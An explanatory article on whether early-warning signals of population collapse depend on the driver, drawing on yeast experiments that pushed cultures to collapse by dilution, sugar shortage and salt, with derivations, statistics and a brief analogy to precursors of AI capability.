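# How the choice of environmental driver changes early-warning signal performance

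## Tipping points, drivers and the signals that precede collapse

An early-warning signal is a measurable change in how a system fluctuates before it collapses or shifts abruptly into a different state. Researchers have looked for such signals in lakes, the climate record and electricity grids, because the quantity people normally watch can stay nearly level until shortly before it drops. They have mostly tested whether a signal appears at all. A narrower question is whether a signal that works under one driver, or outside pressure, still works when a different driver pushes the same system to the same collapse. The clearest evidence comes from laboratory yeast. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, drove yeast populations to collapse in two ways and got a stronger warning in one than in the other.

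The driver is the outside condition whose change pushes a system towards collapse. For a fish stock, it might be fishing intensity. For the yeast, it was the share of the population that the experimenters discarded each day, or the amount of sugar they supplied.

### Why a small population of yeast dies out

Budding yeast can live on sucrose (table sugar), which it splits into glucose and fructose using invertase, an enzyme in the cell wall. This happens outside the cell, so nearly all of the glucose and fructose drifts away before the cell can absorb it. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, put the share that the producing cell keeps at about 1%. Cells in a dense culture can live on the sugars their neighbours lose, but cells in a sparse culture grow slowly because they have little more than what they retain themselves.

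*Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* (Koschwanez, Foster and Murray, 2011) shows how much yeast cells growing on sucrose depend on their neighbours. The researchers sorted between 1 and 512 cells into each of many small wells and left them undisturbed for 85 hours. At a sucrose concentration of 16 millimolar, very few of the wells that began with one cell showed growth, while every well that began with 512 did. At half that concentration, even 512 cells failed to grow. Single cells grew without trouble on a modest dose of glucose and fructose, so the cells were healthy, but when there were too few of them they could not feed themselves on sucrose.

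Slow growth at low density kills a population only when something removes cells faster than the sparse ones can replace them. The population then has a strong Allee effect, meaning that its growth rate is negative at low numbers and positive at intermediate ones. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) removed cells by dilution. Each day they moved a small fraction of the culture into fresh medium and discarded the rest. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one part in 750, so the culture had to multiply 750-fold before the next transfer to maintain its size. With the growth rates that Dai and colleagues used in their 2015 simulations, a culture that stays sparse all day multiplies only about 400-fold, so it shrinks every day until it dies out, while a dense culture under the same treatment replaces its losses.

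Such a population has two stable states, survival and extinction, with an unstable threshold between them. In the 2012 experiment, cultures that started above the threshold converged on a single steady density, and those that started below it died out. Among replicates that started close to the threshold, some survived and others did not, by chance. Dai and colleagues repeated the procedure at eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, the yeast could always reach the surviving state, which fits the 400-fold figure. From 500 to 1,600, the outcome depended on a culture's starting density. As dilution increased over this range, the stable density fell and the threshold rose until the two met and both disappeared. At higher dilution, extinction was the only stable state, and every population collapsed.

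A fold bifurcation is a tipping point at which a stable state meets an unstable threshold. It is named for the graph of the equilibria against the driver, which shows a curve that folds back on itself. At the fold, a tiny further change in the driver removes the state in which the population survives, and a tiny change back does not restore the population. Dai and colleagues cite the sardine stocks off California and Japan in the late 1940s and the Canadian cod fishery in the 1990s as likely cases. They also point out that a population can come close to the fold without a large drop in its numbers, so counting fish or yeast cells is a poor way to predict the collapse.

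### The ball in the valley

The usual picture is a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's horizontal position represents population density, and the slope beneath it sets how fast it rolls downhill. The bottom of a valley is the state in which the population survives. A ridge on the low-density side of the valley is the unstable threshold, and beyond it the ground slopes down to extinction.

The valley has two properties that are easy to confuse, stability and resilience. Stability is how fast the ball returns to the bottom after a small push. The recovery rate, λ, measures it, and it depends only on the curvature of the ground at the bottom. Resilience is the distance from the bottom to the ridge, so it depends on ground that the ball may never have reached. For the yeast, resilience is the stable density minus the unstable density, in cells per microlitre, which is the largest sudden loss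 the population can take and still recover. A valley can be wide with a nearly flat floor or narrow with steep sides, so high resilience does not imply high stability.

Researchers use "resilience" inconsistently. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues use it for both the width of the valley and the speed of return in their 2009 review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, which did much to organise the field. Elsewhere, "engineering resilience" means the speed and "ecological resilience" means the width. The yeast result depends on the difference between the two.

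A driver differs from a disturbance in that it reshapes the landscape, whereas a disturbance moves only the ball. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) explain in *Early warning signals* that as conditions worsen, a disturbance of a given kind becomes more likely to push the system over the ridge. Dai and colleagues showed this in 2012 by exposing yeast populations at several fixed dilution factors to the same one-day salt shock of 30 grams per litre. Populations under light dilution recovered and those under heavier dilution went extinct, although all had been stable before the salt was added.

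As a fold approaches, the ridge moves in on the valley floor and the ground between them flattens. At the fold itself the bottom and the ridge merge into a level shelf, and a ball pushed slightly off its place has no slope to bring it back. The fall of the recovery rate towards zero on the way there is critical slowing down. Scheffer and colleagues illustrate it with about the simplest model that will do:

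dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b), with b larger than a

Here x is the state of the system, c is a positive constant that sets the pace, a is the stable state, and b is the unstable state, which marks the threshold. If the system is displaced a small distance e from a, then de/dt ≈ −c(b − a)e, so the displacement decays exponentially at the rate λ = c(b − a). This recovery rate is proportional to the distance between the stable state and the threshold, and falls to zero as a and b come together.

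### From the recovery rate to the signals

One could measure λ directly by disturbing the system and timing its return. This is seldom practical for a lake or a fishery, and it is usually unnecessary because weather and chance events constantly disturb real systems. The remaining step is to work out how the resulting fluctuations depend on λ.

Let x(t) now stand for the deviation of the population from its stable density on day t. If nothing else happened, a fraction ρ = exp(−λ) of that deviation would be left a day later. Add a fresh random shock each day, independent of the earlier ones, with mean zero and variance σ²:

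x(t+1) = ρx(t) + noise, with ρ = exp(−λ)

This is a first-order autoregressive process, which Scheffer et al. and Dai et al. both use to relate recovery to fluctuation. Three results follow from it in a few lines.

The first concerns autocorrelation, which is how closely a measurement resembles the one before it. Since tomorrow's deviation is ρ times today's plus noise unrelated to today's, the correlation between successive days (the lag-1 autocorrelation) is simply ρ. Over k days it is ρ multiplied by itself k times, or exp(−λk). This falls to about 37% of its starting value after 1/λ days, and 1/λ is accordingly the autocorrelation time. For the variance, note that once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, tomorrow's variance must equal today's. The equation makes tomorrow's variance ρ² times today's, plus σ². Setting the two equal gives

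variance = σ²/(1 − ρ²)

As λ goes to zero, ρ goes to one, and both the variance and the autocorrelation time grow without limit in this idealised process. A system that recovers slowly still retains most of one day's shock when the next day's arrives, so its states are similar from day to day and the shocks accumulate.

In the 2015 work's yeast growth model, with the parameter values listed there, the recovery rate falls from about 1.27 per day at a dilution factor of 600 to about 0.45 per day at 1,000. Both dilution factors are well below the collapse point, which is near 1,600.

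| | λ = 1.27 per day | λ = 0.45 per day |
|---|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation ρ | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Share of a disturbance left after three days | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Autocorrelation time 1/λ | 0.8 days | 2.2 days |
| Variance | 1.09σ² | 1.69σ² |
| Standard deviation | 1.04σ | 1.30σ |

The lag-1 autocorrelation more than doubles, while the standard deviation rises by only a quarter. The variance depends on the square of ρ, so it stays fairly flat while recovery is quick and climbs steeply near the tipping point. At λ = 0.1 it would be about 5.5σ². However, autocorrelation is harder to estimate from a short record, so it may not be the more useful signal in the laboratory even though it changes more in the formula.

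The variance formula also assumes that σ is constant. A driver that changed the size of the daily shocks would change the variance even if the recovery rate stayed the same. Experimenters often report the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, which rises when the average density falls even if the fluctuations stay the same size. In the 2012 cultures, the standard deviation more than doubled as dilution increased, and the CV rose more than fourfold because the mean also fell. A rising CV is therefore evidence of slowing down, but other changes can also raise it. ρ depends only on λ, as long as this simple process is a fair description.

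### The signals measure stability, and the danger is lost resilience

That derivation depends only on λ, not on the distance to the ridge. Managers have most reason to worry about that distance, because a harsh winter or a bad catch can push a population over the threshold long before the driver reaches the fold. Many small shocks in succession can do the same, and then the speed of recovery matters too. Treating a rise in variance or autocorrelation as a sign of lost resilience therefore assumes that stability and resilience fall together.

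The assumption is safe close to a fold, for a reason Dai and colleagues give in their supplementary text. Near the fold, the curve of equilibria is shaped like a parabola lying on its side, so the gap between the stable and unstable states shrinks as the square root of |E − E₀|, where E is the driver and E₀ is its value at the fold. The recovery rate shrinks as the same square root. The gap and the recovery rate are therefore proportional to each other, and both reach zero at the fold, whichever driver is changing.

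Farther from the tipping point there is no such guarantee, and that is where a warning is useful. The problem arises even in Scheffer and colleagues' simple model. Its recovery rate, λ, is c(b − a), so if a driver only moves a and b closer together, λ falls in proportion to the distance between them. But if a driver halves that distance and also doubles the pace c, resilience halves while the recovery rate stays the same, and neither the autocorrelation nor the variance would reveal the loss. Scheffer and colleagues say that in more realistic models the recovery rate and the size of the basin still change in the same direction, often almost in proportion. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is an observation about particular models, and a different driver can alter different parts of the same model.

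This weakness differs from the better-known ones. Boettiger and colleagues collected cases in which critical slowing down occurs without sudden collapse, or collapse occurs without slowing down. A large enough outside shock can tip a system with no slowing beforehand. In one model of a chaotic prey population, the variance falls as predation approaches the level that wipes the prey out. In other models, variance and autocorrelation rise before a smooth change that involves no tipping point. One possible response to all these cases is to use the signals only in systems known to have a fold. The yeast has a fold, which the experimenters mapped, and it slows down as it approaches the fold under either driver. The open question is how much slowing accompanies a given loss of resilience, and whether that amount depends on the driver.

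If it does, then testing a signal under one driver shows how stability and resilience fall together only along that route to collapse, and a researcher would have to test the signal again before relying on it under another driver. The same doubt applies to any indicator validated under a single driver, including precursors of dangerous AI capability. These precursors are easier or component abilities that evaluators measure because they expect them to appear before the dangerous capability does. A precursor that gave good notice while capability grew through larger training runs might not do so when the capability comes from some other kind of training.

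## Driving yeast to collapse by dilution and by sugar shortage

The most direct way to test whether a warning depends on the driver is to collapse the same system with two different drivers. Dai and colleagues did this with yeast in 2015. In one experiment they raised the dilution, which mimics a rising death rate, and in the other they cut the sucrose. Both were ramp experiments, in which they worsened the driver a little every day until the yeast died out.

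### The two ramps

Each population lived in 200 microlitres of medium in one well of a 96-well plate. After 23 hours of growth, the researchers measured its density by how much light it blocked, then diluted the population for the next day. Both ramps began with a few days at a constant setting so the populations could settle. The researchers then changed one driver by the same percentage every day.

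| | Dilution ramp | Sugar ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | dilution factor 500 (days 1–4) | 5% sucrose (days 1–3) |
| Daily change | up 10% | down 20% |
| Other driver, constant | 2% sucrose | dilution factor 500 |
| Final level | 2,527 (day 21) | 0.05% (day 24) |
| Estimated tipping day | day 16 | day 20 |
| Level on that day | 1,569 | 0.11% |
| Fold, from separate experiments | about 1,600 | about 0.12% |

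A population does not vanish on the day it crosses the fold, so Dai and colleagues needed a rule for dating the crossing. They divided each day's density by the previous day's. In a constant environment this ratio stays close to one. During a ramp it is slightly below one, because the stable density is falling and the population follows it down. Past the fold there is no stable density left to follow, and the ratio drops sharply. They defined the tipping day as the day the average ratio fell below 0.5, meaning that the cultures were losing more than half their density in a day. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, but both dates fall within one daily step of the folds, which they located separately.

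For each ramp, the researchers also kept a control group at the ramp's starting condition. Over three weeks of daily transfers, small pipetting errors might accumulate or the yeast might adapt, and either could widen the differences between cultures even with no tipping point nearby. Such effects should also appear in the controls.

### Twenty cultures instead of one long record

Dai and colleagues calculated each CV from the densities of 20 replicate cultures on a single day. For the autocorrelation, they subtracted the day's average density from each culture's density, correlated the deviations on one day with those on the next, and converted the correlation, ρ, into an autocorrelation time in days. The usual method for a single system, such as a lake, is to remove the slow trend from its record and calculate the variance or autocorrelation in a sliding window. That would not have worked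 here, because there was only one reading a day and the environment changed between readings.

The method assumes that the cultures differ only by chance. A well with persistently better or worse conditions would add to the spread, and because its culture would stay above or below the average every day, it would also look like slow recovery. The researchers excluded replicates on the edges of the plate, leaving 20 of the 36 in each ramp. With all 36 included, the trends were similar and the increases were larger, so the exclusion did not create the result.

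Twenty cultures give a fair estimate of the CV but a poor one of the autocorrelation time. If the densities are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the standard deviation is about 16% of its value. The group's growth model implies a true day-to-day correlation of 0.28 at a dilution factor of 600, and an estimate of that correlation has a standard error of about 0.21. An estimate one standard error too low or too high would give an autocorrelation time of 0.4 or 1.4 days, when the true value is 0.8 days. In the model, the autocorrelation time rises to only 2.2 days by a dilution factor of 1,000, so the noise in a single day's estimate is a large fraction of the change the researchers hoped to detect.

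### What happened to the signals

As dilution increased, the CV and the autocorrelation time both rose substantially at least three days before the tipping day, when the dilution factor was at most about 1,180. Both also rose as sugar ran short, but less clearly. Neither showed a trend in the controls.

To put a number on these trends, the researchers used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that measures how consistently a signal rises. Take every possible pair of days and check whether the signal was higher on the later day. If C pairs went up and D pairs went down, over n days without ties, then

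τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

τ is 1 for a signal that rises every day, −1 for one that falls every day, and near 0 for one with no overall direction. For example, if the CV on four successive days is 10%, 12%, 11% and 15%, it rises in five of the six pairs of days and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

For the CV, τ was 0.71 under dilution and 0.59 under sugar shortage. If there were no trend, a value at least that far from zero would occur by chance about once in 15,000 times in the dilution ramp (P = 6.7 × 10⁻⁵) and about once in 4,500 in the sugar ramp (P = 2.2 × 10⁻⁴). These probabilities match an exact test on 15 and 19 daily values, one for each day before the tipping day in each ramp. If the test used those values, the CV was higher on the later day in 90 of 105 pairs of days under dilution and in 136 of 171 under sugar shortage.

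Kendall's τ for the autocorrelation time was 0.27 under dilution and 0.09 under sugar shortage, and neither value was statistically significant. *Practical guide of using Kendall's τ* (Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu, 2020) gives the variance of τ for n independent values without a trend as 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)). By that formula, τ had to reach roughly 0.4 in the dilution ramp and 0.33 in the sugar ramp to be significant at the 5% level. Because each day's estimate was imprecise, the autocorrelation time may well have risen under both drivers without being detected.

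The ramp may also have weakened this signal. In *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023) calculated that when a driver changes about as fast as the system recovers, the trend in autocorrelation could be distorted, while the variance and the CV still rise as expected. Their calculation covers only simple random noise of constant strength, but it fits the yeast result, where the CV gave the clearer warning under both drivers.

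The ramps therefore firmly support the conclusion that the CV rose before collapse under both dilution and sugar shortage. It is much less certain that the warning was better under dilution, because that claim is based on the gap between 0.71 and 0.59 and the appearance of the plots.

### What Kendall's τ leaves out

τ is still a standard yardstick in this field. *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations* (2026), for example, ranks its signals by the τ between each signal and the driver. It is easy to calculate and has no units, so it can be applied to any signal in any system. But it uses only the order of the values and ignores their size. A CV that creeps from 5% to 6% without a single setback has a τ of 1, while a CV that triples with a few setbacks on the way scores lower. The yeast values of 0.71 and 0.59 thus compare how steadily the CV rose under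 the two drivers. How far it rose is a separate question, and for someone who has to notice the warning against background noise it may be the more important one.

*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) lists three further problems with τ. No value is high enough by itself to signal a tipping point, a high value does not show how far away the tipping point is, and τ can be close to 1 when there is no tipping point. The last problem appeared in simulations of a process whose noise gets stronger as the driver increases. Its average τ over 100 runs was 0.87, compared with averages of 0.68 to 0.84 for simulated systems that were approaching a tipping point.

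Masuda's alternative relies on the expectation that variance should rise at an accelerating rate near a tipping point. It fits a straight line and an accelerating curve to the variance as the driver changes, and gives a warning only if the curve fits clearly better three times in a row. It raised no false alarms in the 100 runs with strengthening noise, and it detected at least 93% of the approaching tipping points in each set of simulations. However, it had 100 measurements at each of up to 50 driver levels. The yeast ramps had 20 cultures on 15 or 19 days, so the test would probably have had trouble telling a curve from a line. False alarms are less of a concern for the yeast, since the group had mapped the folds independently.

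The shape of a signal matters too. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* (2024) describes signals that fall at first and then climb steadily as the tipping point nears. These signals are useful, but including the early fall in the calculation lowers their τ. For example, when Proverbio and colleagues reanalysed the 2012 yeast experiments at fixed dilution factors, they found that autocorrelation dropped before rising sharply just short of the collapse point. A low τ for autocorrelation may therefore hide a late but real warning. Other signals rise quickly while the system is still safe, then level off or decline just when a warning is needed.

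Statisticians also disagree about how to judge whether τ is significant. The difficulty comes mostly from sliding windows, which share most of their data with their neighbours, so a chance rise in one carries over into the next. Chen and colleagues found that a τ higher than 90% of those from trendless series when the window covers 5% of the record is higher than only 60% when the window covers half. They recommended a modified version of the Mann-Kendall test, the standard significance test for τ, which allows for this carry-over. Gamot, Thibeau--Sutre and Van Dooren (2026), in *On the robustness of Mann-Kendall tests used to forecast critical transitions*, reached the opposite conclusion after simulating systems that stayed at a fixed distance from a tipping point, so that any apparent trend was due to chance. They applied tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. With windows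 half as long as the record, a common choice, the tests gave false alarms more than half the time, even in their modified versions. One alternative they suggest is to fit a trendless model to the data, simulate many series from it, and count how often τ is at least as high as the observed value.

This problem mostly does not affect the yeast ramps, because the researchers calculated each day's CV from that day's densities alone. Successive values are still not fully independent, because the same cultures continue from day to day and one that is unusually dense today will tend to be dense tomorrow. If densities are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ from one day to the next, their variances have a correlation of ρ², which is about 0.08 when ρ is 0.28 and 0.41 when ρ is 0.64. The published P values are therefore probably somewhat too small, but they are low enough that the rise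 in the CV would most likely remain significant after a correction.

### Is the gap between the drivers real?

Each P value compares a single ramp with no trend, and the paper's main text reports no test of whether the two ramps differ. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of τ is 0.19 for a trendless series of 15 values and 0.17 for one of 19, both larger than the gap of 0.12. This comparison is rough and no substitute for a proper test, because the formula does not strictly apply to series with a trend, but it gives little reason to trust a gap of that size.

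Each driver was also ramped only once. The 20 cultures make each day's CV more precise, but they yield a single sequence of CVs and therefore a single τ. A second dilution ramp, with new medium and a new starting culture, would have given a different τ, and nobody can tell from one ramp how different. Three or four repeats of each ramp would have been far more informative than additional wells.

The ramps also differed in more than the driver. Both started at the same dilution factor, but the sugar ramp began at 5% sucrose and the dilution ramp at 2%. The sugar-ramp cultures reached about 2% only on day 7. If the CV fluctuated without a trend during the six days before that and then rose at every measurement, its τ would average 0.91. In the dilution ramp, four settling days followed by the same uninterrupted rise would give 0.94. The richer start could therefore account for some of the gap,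 but this effect alone would explain only about a quarter of it.

The speeds of the two ramps are harder to compare. Sucrose fell by 20% a day and the dilution factor rose by 10% a day, but the units are not comparable, and sucrose had to change much more before the cultures tipped. It fell about 44-fold before the tipping day, while the dilution factor only tripled. Counted from the condition that both ramps passed through, a dilution factor of 500 with about 2% sucrose, the cultures took 12 days to tip under dilution and 13 under sugar shortage, so the overall pace was similar. The populations may still have lost stability at different rates in the last few days, when most of the warning appears. Slow recovery also makes a population lag behind a changing driver, so each day's densities partly reflect the milder conditions of the days before.

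Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of ramp speed from that of the driver. To remove the effect of ramp speed, they also measured fluctuations in populations that had settled at fixed levels of dilution or sucrose.

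## Comparing the signals at equal loss of resilience

Dai and colleagues describe the experiment at fixed conditions as an infinitely slow ramp, which removes the effect of ramp speed. But to claim that a signal is stronger under dilution than under sugar shortage, one must also compare them at the same distance from collapse, and the two distances are in different units. The fold is about 1,100 units away from a dilution factor of 500, near 1,600, and about 1.88 percentage points away from 2% sucrose, near 0.12%.

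Expressing each distance as a percentage of the way to the fold does not help, because where a given percentage falls depends on the scale. Halfway from 2% to 0.12% sucrose is 1.06% on a linear scale but 0.49% on a logarithmic one, where equal steps are equal percentage cuts. For dilution, halfway is 1,050 on the linear scale and about 890 on the logarithmic one. There is no biological reason to prefer either scale, but the choice matters because a signal that looks weak at 1.06% sucrose may look strong at 0.49%.

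Dai and colleagues therefore compared the signals at equal resilience, which is measured in cells per microlitre under either driver. Two populations that can each survive a sudden loss of 50,000 cells per microlitre are equally safe from that kind of shock, even if one is short of sugar and the other is losing most of its cells to dilution.

### Measuring resilience and stability from daily growth

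For dilution, the group reused its 2012 data at seven dilution factors (500, 750, 1,000, 1,133, 1,266, 1,400 and 1,600), all with 2% sucrose. It then ran a new experiment at nine sucrose levels, from 2.0% down to 0.16%, all at a dilution factor of 500. Both series therefore start from the same mildest condition, a dilution factor of 500 with 2% sucrose.

After the populations had settled, the researchers tracked their densities for five days. They had at least 46 replicates at each dilution factor, but for sucrose the number they used fell from 53 at 2.0% to 21 at 0.16%. The standard error of a single day's standard deviation is about 10% of its value with 53 cultures and about 16% with 21, so the sucrose estimates are least precise near the fold. Averaging over five days reduces this error, but by less than it would if successive days were independent.

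Resilience and stability both come from the growth curve, which relates a culture's density on one day to its density on the next:

n(t+1) = f(n(t))

At an equilibrium the two densities are equal. The researchers took the stable density, n_s, to be the average of the settled replicates. The unstable density, n_u, is harder to find because no culture stays there. They estimated it from sparse cultures whose density had changed by no more than a factor of two in a day (three in the sucrose experiment), by fitting the daily growth ratio and finding where it crossed one. Resilience is then

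r = n_s − n_u

Stability comes from the slope of the growth curve at n_s. If a culture is a small distance x from the stable density, then a day later its distance is approximately f′(n_s) times x, where f′(n_s) is that slope. The fraction of a deviation that is left after one day is exp(−λ), so

λ = −ln f′(n_s)

For example, if a culture is 10% below the stable density one day and 4% below it the next, the slope is 0.4 and the recovery rate is 0.92 per day. At the fold, the growth curve just touches the line on which tomorrow's density equals today's, so the slope is one and the recovery rate is zero.

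Dai and colleagues estimated the slope from cultures within 50% of the stable density. The curve bends within this wide window, so the result is closer to an average slope than to the slope at n_s. Very near the fold, the window can also include the unstable density. The stability estimates are therefore more reliable at moderate stress than in the last conditions before collapse.

### The three drivers compared

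For the same loss of resilience, the CV and autocorrelation time rose more under dilution than under sugar shortage. Stability also fell faster under dilution. A population short of sugar could lose much of its resilience while still recovering fairly quickly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations changed less.

The group then tried a third driver, salt, at six concentrations from 0 to 300 millimolar, with 2% sucrose and a dilution factor of 500. Salt makes it harder for cells to hold water. The highest dose was well below the lethal level, and the experiment lasted less than a week, so the researchers expected little adaptation. The salt populations also approached a fold. For a given loss of resilience, their stability fell and their CV rose by amounts between those for dilution and sucrose.

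The two rankings should match, as they do here, if the driver affects the signal through the recovery rate. The match alone is modest evidence, because two unrelated rankings of three drivers agree by chance one time in six. The salt data also came from a different instrument and covered three days instead of five. The theory linking slow recovery to both signals adds a good deal of support.

Another possible explanation is that dilution causes larger random shocks, which would raise the CV without changing recovery. The measured stability is evidence against this being the whole explanation, because the slope of the growth curve does not depend on the size of the shocks. The autocorrelation time is also evidence against it, but it is not fully independent of the measured stability. If a group of settled cultures has the same spread on two successive days, the slope of a line fitted to the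 second day's densities against the first day's equals their lag-1 autocorrelation, so the method itself produces some agreement between the two measures.

The size of the gap between dilution and sucrose is less certain than its direction. In the sucrose experiment, the researchers excluded cultures on the edges of the plate and cultures whose density jumped by more than 20,000 cells per microlitre from one day to the next, presumably because of pipetting errors. Some of those jumps may have been real, particularly near the fold. When all cultures were included, the trends were similar but the signals rose further, so the exclusions made the sucrose warning look weaker. They also filtered the dilution cultures, and repeating the comparison with both sets unfiltered would show how much of the gap depends on the filtering.

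Dai and colleagues also used the fixed-condition results to reinterpret the ramps. For each of the ten days before the tipping day, they worked out the resilience that corresponded to that day's dilution factor or sucrose level and compared it with that day's CV. Again the CV rose more under dilution for a given loss of resilience. They conclude that the stability–resilience relation explains the difference between the ramps "to some extent", which is fair given that each ramp ran only once.

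### Why the shape of the curve matters

On a graph of stability (vertical axis) against resilience (horizontal axis), a healthy population starts at the upper right. As a driver worsens, the population moves towards the origin, where both quantities are zero. Every driver that leads to a fold takes the population to the origin, but the path can differ between drivers.

On a convex route, the curve lies below the straight line between its two ends, so stability falls quickly at first, while the population can still survive a large loss. On a concave route, the curve lies above the line, and the loss the population can survive shrinks while stability is still high. In the yeast, dilution gave a more convex curve than sucrose did.

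Two invented curves show how much this can matter. In both, x is the fraction of resilience left and y is the fraction of the recovery rate left. The convex curve is y = x(1 + x)/2 and the concave curve is y = x(3 − x)/2. Both are nearly straight close to the origin, as they must be near a fold. If the recovery rate starts at 1.2 per day and the daily random shocks stay the same size, the variance formula for a first-order autoregressive process gives the following results.

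| Resilience left | Recovery rate left, convex | Recovery rate left, concave | Rise in standard deviation, convex | Rise in standard deviation, concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 66% | 84% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 38% | 63% | 24% | 8% |
| 25% | 16% | 34% | 71% | 27% |
| 10% | 6% | 15% | 171% | 76% |

Suppose a manager can detect a 25% rise in the standard deviation. The manager would detect it with about half of the resilience left on the convex route, but with only about a quarter left on the concave route. If a bad season then removes 40% of the original resilience at once, only the population on the convex route survives.

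A concave curve gets steeper towards the origin, so the signal rises sharply at the end after its late start. Dai and colleagues warn against relying on this rise, because a disturbance may well tip the population before it comes, and a useful warning has to leave time to reverse the damage.

Even on the more favourable dilution route, the signals start to rise at different points. In the 2012 experiments, Dai and colleagues found that the CV and the standard deviation began to rise substantially at a dilution factor of around 1,000. The autocorrelation time rose markedly only above 1,200, from less than two days to more than a week. Anyone relying on the autocorrelation time would therefore have missed the earlier part of the warning, even with dozens of replicates.

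The shape also matters if the driver changes partway through. If a population is already short of sugar and its death rate then begins to rise, Dai and colleagues expect stability to start falling faster relative to resilience. Someone who had calibrated the signal during the sugar shortage would then overestimate the loss of resilience.

### Cells lost or fraction lost

All of these comparisons depend on measuring resilience in cells per microlitre. That unit suits shocks that remove a fixed number of individuals, such as the catch under a fishing quota. Many shocks instead remove a fraction of the population, as a cold winter might kill 90% of a herd whether it has 100 members or 1,000. For such cases, Dai and colleagues suggest measuring resilience as the ratio of the stable density to the unstable density, but they compare the drivers only in cells per microlitre.

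The result could depend on whether resilience is measured as the number of cells a culture can lose and still survive or as the fraction, because low sucrose makes the whole culture less dense. In a less dense culture, the same fraction is a smaller number of cells.

The group's growth model shows how large this effect might be. With a dilution factor of 600, a carrying capacity (the highest density the medium can support) of 176,000 cells per microlitre, and the published values for the other parameters, the recovery rate is 1.27 per day. Raising the dilution factor to about 810 lowers the rate to 0.82 per day, as does cutting the carrying capacity by 70%, a crude way to represent low sucrose.

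| | Starting condition | Dilution factor raised | Carrying capacity cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, per day | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Resilience, cells per microlitre | 138,000 | 113,000 | 34,000 |
| Largest survivable loss, as a fraction | 99% | 96% | 96% |

The recovery rate is the same after the cut in carrying capacity as after the extra dilution, but the cut removes about three-quarters of the resilience measured in cells, while the dilution removes less than a fifth. If resilience is measured as a fraction of the carrying capacity, the two changes reduce it equally. This holds all the way to the fold from that starting point, because in the model both equilibria, expressed as fractions of the carrying capacity, depend on a single combination of the dilution factor and the carrying capacity, and so does the recovery rate.

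Real sugar shortage also slows the growth of cells at low density. In the model, that reduces the fraction of its cells a population can lose without collapsing at a given recovery rate, so some difference between sucrose and dilution should remain. How much of the measured gap would remain is unknown. The group's data are public, so it should be possible to repeat the comparison using the ratio. Until someone does, the finding that dilution gives the stronger warning applies to losses counted in cells, and it may be considerably weaker for losses of a fixed share of the population.

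### Steady pressure and repeated small shocks

A population can cross the threshold in ways other than a single sudden loss. Scheffer and colleagues' simple model, dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b), shows how the appropriate measure changes with the kind of disturbance. In this model, resilience is r = b − a and the recovery rate is λ = cr.

A steady push towards the threshold meets the most resistance halfway between a and b, where the system moves back towards a at a rate of λr/4. A push that always stays weaker than this cannot drive the system across the threshold. *From Flows to Maps* (2026) uses the same idea to calculate how strong a sustained disturbance must be to drive a model of grazed vegetation out of its vegetated state. The required strength falls to zero at the fold, as resilience does, but before the fold it depends on both the distance to the threshold and how strongly the system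 pulls back.

Many small random shocks can also add up to a crossing. The relevant quantity then is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, which one finds by adding up the resistance along the whole route from a to b. In this model the height is

barrier height = λr²/6

Dai and colleagues use the same scaling, stability times resilience squared, for the yeast. The expected lifetime of the state, meaning the average time before random shocks carry the system over the ridge, increases exponentially with the barrier height. *Universality of noise-induced resilience restoration in spatially-extended ecological systems* (2020) gives the standard formula for weak noise, named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers. For the simple model it becomes

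expected lifetime = (2π/λ) exp(λr²/(3s²))

where s² is the intensity of the noise. Suppose the exponent λr²/(3s²) is 12. Halving the recovery rate while resilience stays the same shortens the expected lifetime about 200-fold. Halving resilience while the recovery rate stays the same shortens it about 8,000-fold. Lost stability is therefore dangerous in its own right, but lost resilience is worse.

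For these two kinds of disturbance, the ranking of the drivers does not change. If two populations have equally high barriers, the one on the convex route must have more resilience and less stability than the one on the concave route, because at equal resilience its lower stability would give it a lower barrier. It therefore fluctuates more at the same level of risk. With the two invented curves, when three-quarters of the barrier height has gone, the recovery rate is at 56% of its starting value on the convex route and 71% on the concave route. This gap is smaller than the one at equal resilience.

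Dai and colleagues suggest using the expected lifetime in place of resilience for systems that often switch states by chance. It would let us compare drivers in units of time, which is probably what a manager most wants to know, but it is hard to estimate. *Reconstructing ecological community dynamics from limited observations* (2025) notes that the original method needs long and dense records, and that small errors in the estimated pull, noise or threshold can greatly change the estimate. A driver might also change the noise strength, and then two populations with the same barrier height would have different lifetimes.

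### Systems with more than one variable

Yeast is an easy case because a single number, the density, describes the population well. The threshold is therefore a single point, which the population can reach from only one direction. With several variables the threshold becomes a boundary, and a system may be close to it in one direction and far from it in another. *Resilience Analysis for Competing Populations* (2019) suggests measuring the distance only in directions where disturbances are plausible. That is sensible, but it requires knowing what kinds of disturbance to expect.

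A single boundary can sometimes account for the effects of many kinds of shock. In *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation*, researchers exposed cells carrying a synthetic genetic switch to eight shocks, including heat, salt and ethanol. At a given level of the chemical used as the driver, one boundary accounted well for the fraction of cells that switched state under each shock. Raising the chemical from 2 to 8 nanograms per millilitre moved the boundary closer to the cells' stable state.

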